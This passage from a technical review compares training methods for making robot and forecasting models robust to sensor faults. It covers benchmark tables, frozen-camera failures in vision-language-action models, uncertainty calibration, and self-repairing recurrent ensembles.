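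The four sensors were probably among the easier ones to do without. They measure joints that no motor drives, and Peri and colleagues never removed a sensor that the low-level controller needs. A policy that can walk without any of the four must be getting the information from the motor joints and its memory. A policy trained without these sensors from the start might have walked equally well and would be a useful comparison. Training took 70.1 hours instead of 70 for Cassie, but 28% and 54% longer for two of the arm tasks.

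### Three methods on one transformer

In MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues applied three defences to TST, the transformer in their comparison: sensor dropout, adversarial training and the pretraining from *From Faults to Features*. The table uses the same scales as their comparison of architectures, where 1.0 in either error column would mean the best result on every dataset. It also includes CatBoost, an ordinary boosted-tree model, for comparison.

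| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Relative to own clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TST, ordinary training | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |
| TST, pretraining | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 |
| TST, sensor dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| CatBoost, ordinary training | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |

All three methods improve the ratio in the last column, partly because they raise clean error, which is the denominator. Clean error rose by 33% with adversarial training, 27% with dropout and 20% with pretraining. Error under faults fell by 3% with adversarial training and 11% with pretraining, but rose by 10% with dropout. CatBoost, without any special training, had lower error than all three versions, both with and without faults.

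On clean heart-rate data, the three versions were off by 12.1 to 15.5 beats per minute, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary transformer. Under faults, the pretrained version's average error on the heart-rate data was slightly higher than that from always guessing the average heart rate.

Dropout probably reduced accuracy partly because the dropout rate was extreme. Each training window kept a random set of channels, with every possible non-empty set equally likely, so half the channels were missing on average. The race-car data have 22 channels and therefore about 4.2 million possible sets, only one of which is complete. Even with the largest of the three race-car recordings, the model would have trained on a complete window only about three times. Complete windows were therefore almost as unfamiliar to it as faulty ones are to a model trained without dropout. A lower dropout rate would probably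 reduce accuracy less, but the benchmark didn't test one.

### The 1.034 result

The model trained with dropout did best when a detector was assumed to identify the faulty channel and the software replaced all its readings in the window with their training average. The model's error was then 1.034 times its error on clean inputs, against a ratio of 1.718 for the ordinary transformer. Its ratio was the best of all nine models on every dataset. This follows from its training, which included channels set to their average.

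Measured against the ordinary transformer's clean error, the advantage is smaller:

| Condition | Ordinary transformer | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors healthy | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| One channel replaced by its average | 1.72 | 1.31 |

These are averages across very different datasets, so they are only a rough guide. On these figures, the dropout model has the lower average error only if a channel is missing more than about 40% of the time. Most systems would do better to run the ordinary model while the sensors are working and switch to the dropout model after an alarm.

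The figure of 1.034 also assumes that the detector is always right. If it misses a fault, the dropout model receives the faulty reading, and an undetected bias gives an average ratio of 1.75. A detector that misses 30% of biases would therefore raise the ratio to

0.7 × 1.034 + 0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 1.25.

This is probably somewhat pessimistic, because the biases that detectors miss tend to be small and do less harm. Detectors can also raise the alarm late. If the carrying robot's detector needs a second to notice a 3 N bias, ten forecasts will already have used the biased readings, and the software must blank the bad readings already in the window as well as the new ones.

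A false alarm that blanks a healthy channel raises the dropout model's error by about 3% and the ordinary model's by 72%. A designer who uses the dropout model all the time can therefore set a more sensitive alarm threshold than would be practical for a robot that stops at every alarm. If the system instead switches between the two models, a false alarm raises the error more, from 1.00 to 1.31.

MuViS-C corrupts one channel at a time, and the result depends on how well the other channels can replace it. The ratio was between 1.01 and 1.02 on the three race-car recordings, with 22 channels. It was 1.10 for heart rate, with six channels, and 1.16 for battery charge, with seven. Each ratio is an average over channels, so it can hide a channel that the others cannot replace. The force channel on the carrying robot is probably hard to replace in this way, because the model forecasts the same quantity.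 Channels can also fail together, as when a table hides the partner's hip, elbow and wrist. The dropout model was trained with many channels missing, but the benchmark did not test it that way.

Replacing the reading is also not always the best response to a known fault. If the person pushes with 80 N and the sensor clips at 50 N, the reading is 30 N too low, but replacing it with an average of perhaps 4 N would make it 76 N too low. The dropout model's ratio under hard clipping was 1.020 with the clipped readings left in place, slightly better than with the channel replaced. The benchmark's clipping is mild at most severities, but a clipped reading marked as a lower bound on the force would be more useful to the carrying robot than an average.

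### Mixed results in forecasting

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues compared seven methods for making forecasting models more robust, using up to five architectures on each of four datasets. One method, fault augmentation, trains models on simulated faults from seven families separate from the eight faults used for scoring. Adversarial training adds worst-case perturbations, while randomized training adds random ones. The table gives the change in the worst-fault ratio, averaged over the architectures, as a range over three repetitions of the whole training process. Negative numbers are improvements.

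| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer station | Freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomized training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |

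Adversarial and randomized training helped on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where wrong values, especially noise, did the most damage. In the first repetition on the Beijing data, adversarial training lowered the average ratio from 1.38 to 1.25. On the freeway data, the worst faults were frozen or missing channels, and adversarial training raised the ratio slightly. This is plausible because adversarial training changes each reading by only a fraction of a standard deviation, which does not resemble the loss of a whole channel. Fault augmentation lowered the freeway ratio slightly in every repetition.

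In two of the three repetitions on the freeway data, adversarial training lowered the error both on clean data and under the worst fault. The ratio still got worse because the clean error fell by more.

The large ranges for Beijing come mostly from one PatchTST model, whose error more than tripled under its worst fault before any method was applied. Without PatchTST, fault augmentation improved the Beijing ratio by only 0.02 to 0.03 in every repetition. Ensembles are the safest choice here because they lowered the error on clean data for all four datasets in every repetition, though they don't consistently reduce the damage from faults.

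The loss of accuracy on clean data and the gain in robustness are both smaller than in MuViS-C, and a likely reason is how each benchmark chose its settings. Windmann and colleagues picked the version of each model with the lowest error on clean validation data, which favours mild perturbations. Brandt and colleagues tuned adversarial training for a combination of clean error and robustness, because they expected tuning on clean data alone to select something close to ordinary training. A designer therefore has to decide how much accuracy on healthy sensors to give up before choosing a setting, and neither benchmark's rule determines the right amount for a particular robot.

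### Faults absent from training

The results for individual faults in MuViS-C show how well each kind of training generalizes. The figures are again relative to each version's own error on clean inputs.

| Fault | Ordinary | Adversarial | Pretraining | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clipping | 1.190 | 1.084 | 1.079 | 1.020 |
| Outliers | 1.344 | 1.183 | 1.131 | 1.368 |
| Scaling | 1.671 | 1.215 | 1.405 | 1.484 |
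| Drift, straight | 1.836 | 1.265 | 1.205 | 1.531 |
| Noise | 1.839 | 1.348 | 1.534 | 1.890 |
| Bias | 2.275 | 1.428 | 1.365 | 1.750 |
| Stuck value | 2.526 | 1.509 | 1.456 | 1.725 |

Pretraining used only averages, biases and noise, yet it worked well against drift, which looks much like a bias within a short window. It helped less against scaling, which changes the size of a channel's fluctuations as well as its level. Dropout did not help against noise or outliers, since a model trained to predict without a channel still uses it when the channel appears to be working.

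A frozen camera image is harder to recognise as missing data than a black one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm with one camera on the scene and another on its wrist. The model π0.5 completed 95.3% of tasks with both cameras working, 21.3% with the wrist camera black from the start, and none with the wrist image frozen.

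The two faults also differed in how the arm failed. With the black image, the arm touched something other than its target in 1.4% of time steps, and the contact force did not stay above 100 N for five steps in any run. With the frozen image, the arm touched something other than its target in 19.5% of time steps, and the force stayed above 100 N for five steps in 36% of runs. For the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist image, the arm moved in almost the same direction as with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, its commands were unrelated to the correct ones. The frozen image matched the scene well at first but less well as the arm moved.

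Suh and colleagues also tested training with blacked-out cameras. It raised success in some conditions, but in others the robot made more unwanted contact or disturbed nearby objects more. A robot that continues with a bad view can do more damage than one that stops, so a higher success rate alone does not show that the training made it safer. On a real arm, before any such training, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials with the scene camera black, but it hit something in two of those nine.

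### Effects on stated confidence

Neither benchmark measures confidence, and Peri and colleagues report only rewards, success rates and walking times, so there is little direct evidence on whether training on faulty inputs makes a predictor's uncertainty ranges better calibrated.

In principle it can, if the model predicts a mean and a variance and the fault is recognisable. When a marker shows that the force channel is missing, the model can learn a wide range for that case and keep a narrow one for healthy sensors. A fault that looks like ordinary data is harder. Suppose that the model's normal error is 0.5 N and that 5% of training windows carry an unrecognisable bias of +3 or −3 N. The loss is then lowest at

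σ = √(0.5² + 0.05 × 3²) ≈ 0.84 N,

and a 3 N miss is 3.6 standard deviations away instead of six. This is an improvement, but the miss is still far outside the 95% range. If the designer injects the bias into half the windows, σ rises to 2.2 N. The miss is then only 1.4 standard deviations away, but every forecast from a healthy sensor has a range more than four times too wide.

The predicted range thus depends on how often the designer injects faults, a rate usually chosen for accuracy and not to match how often sensors fail. Rescaling the ranges on held-out data with a realistic share of faults would correct this on average, but designers seldom know that share. Training with missing inputs does not always prevent confident errors either. The touch-sensing model of Jin and colleagues was trained that way and still made them when only its wrist camera was available.

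### Retraining after the fault

A robot could also learn to cope with a fault after it happens. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a group of recurrent networks that each receive a different random subset of the sensor readings. A fault in one sensor then misleads only some of the members. Each member returns an action with a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ², and the software merges them one at a time:

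k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²), new mean = μ̄ + k(μₙ − μ̄),

where μ̄ and σ̄² describe the members merged so far. The software then treats the merged action as the right answer and adjusts every member towards it after each step. No person has to supply corrections.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had a small constant shift in the measured angle of one leg. Without the updates, the robot could not move, however many readings each member received. After 100 episodes with the updates, the versions whose members received 50% or 70% of the readings were close to their original performance, but the version whose members received every reading never recovered. Masking alone was not enough, although it was for Cassie, probably because Cassie's software blanked the sensors known to have failed, while the members here received the shifted angle with nothing to mark it as faulty.

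The repair depends on misled members having a high variance. In the push forecast, suppose one member does not use the faulty sensor and forecasts 2 N with a variance of 1, while a misled member forecasts 5 N. If the misled member's variance is 9, the merged forecast is 2.3 N, close to the truth. If it is confidently wrong, with a variance of 0.25, the merged forecast is 4.4 N, and the next update pulls the good member towards the error.

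All the tests were in simulation, and they did not cover several faults at once or faults that depend on the robot's own actions. Saturation depends on those actions because the robot's movement adds to the load on the sensor. The need for practice is another obstacle for the carrying robot. The simulated robot could fail for many episodes while it adjusted, but a person holding the other end of a bar would have to put up with every failed attempt. The adjusted policy would also differ from the one the designer had tested.
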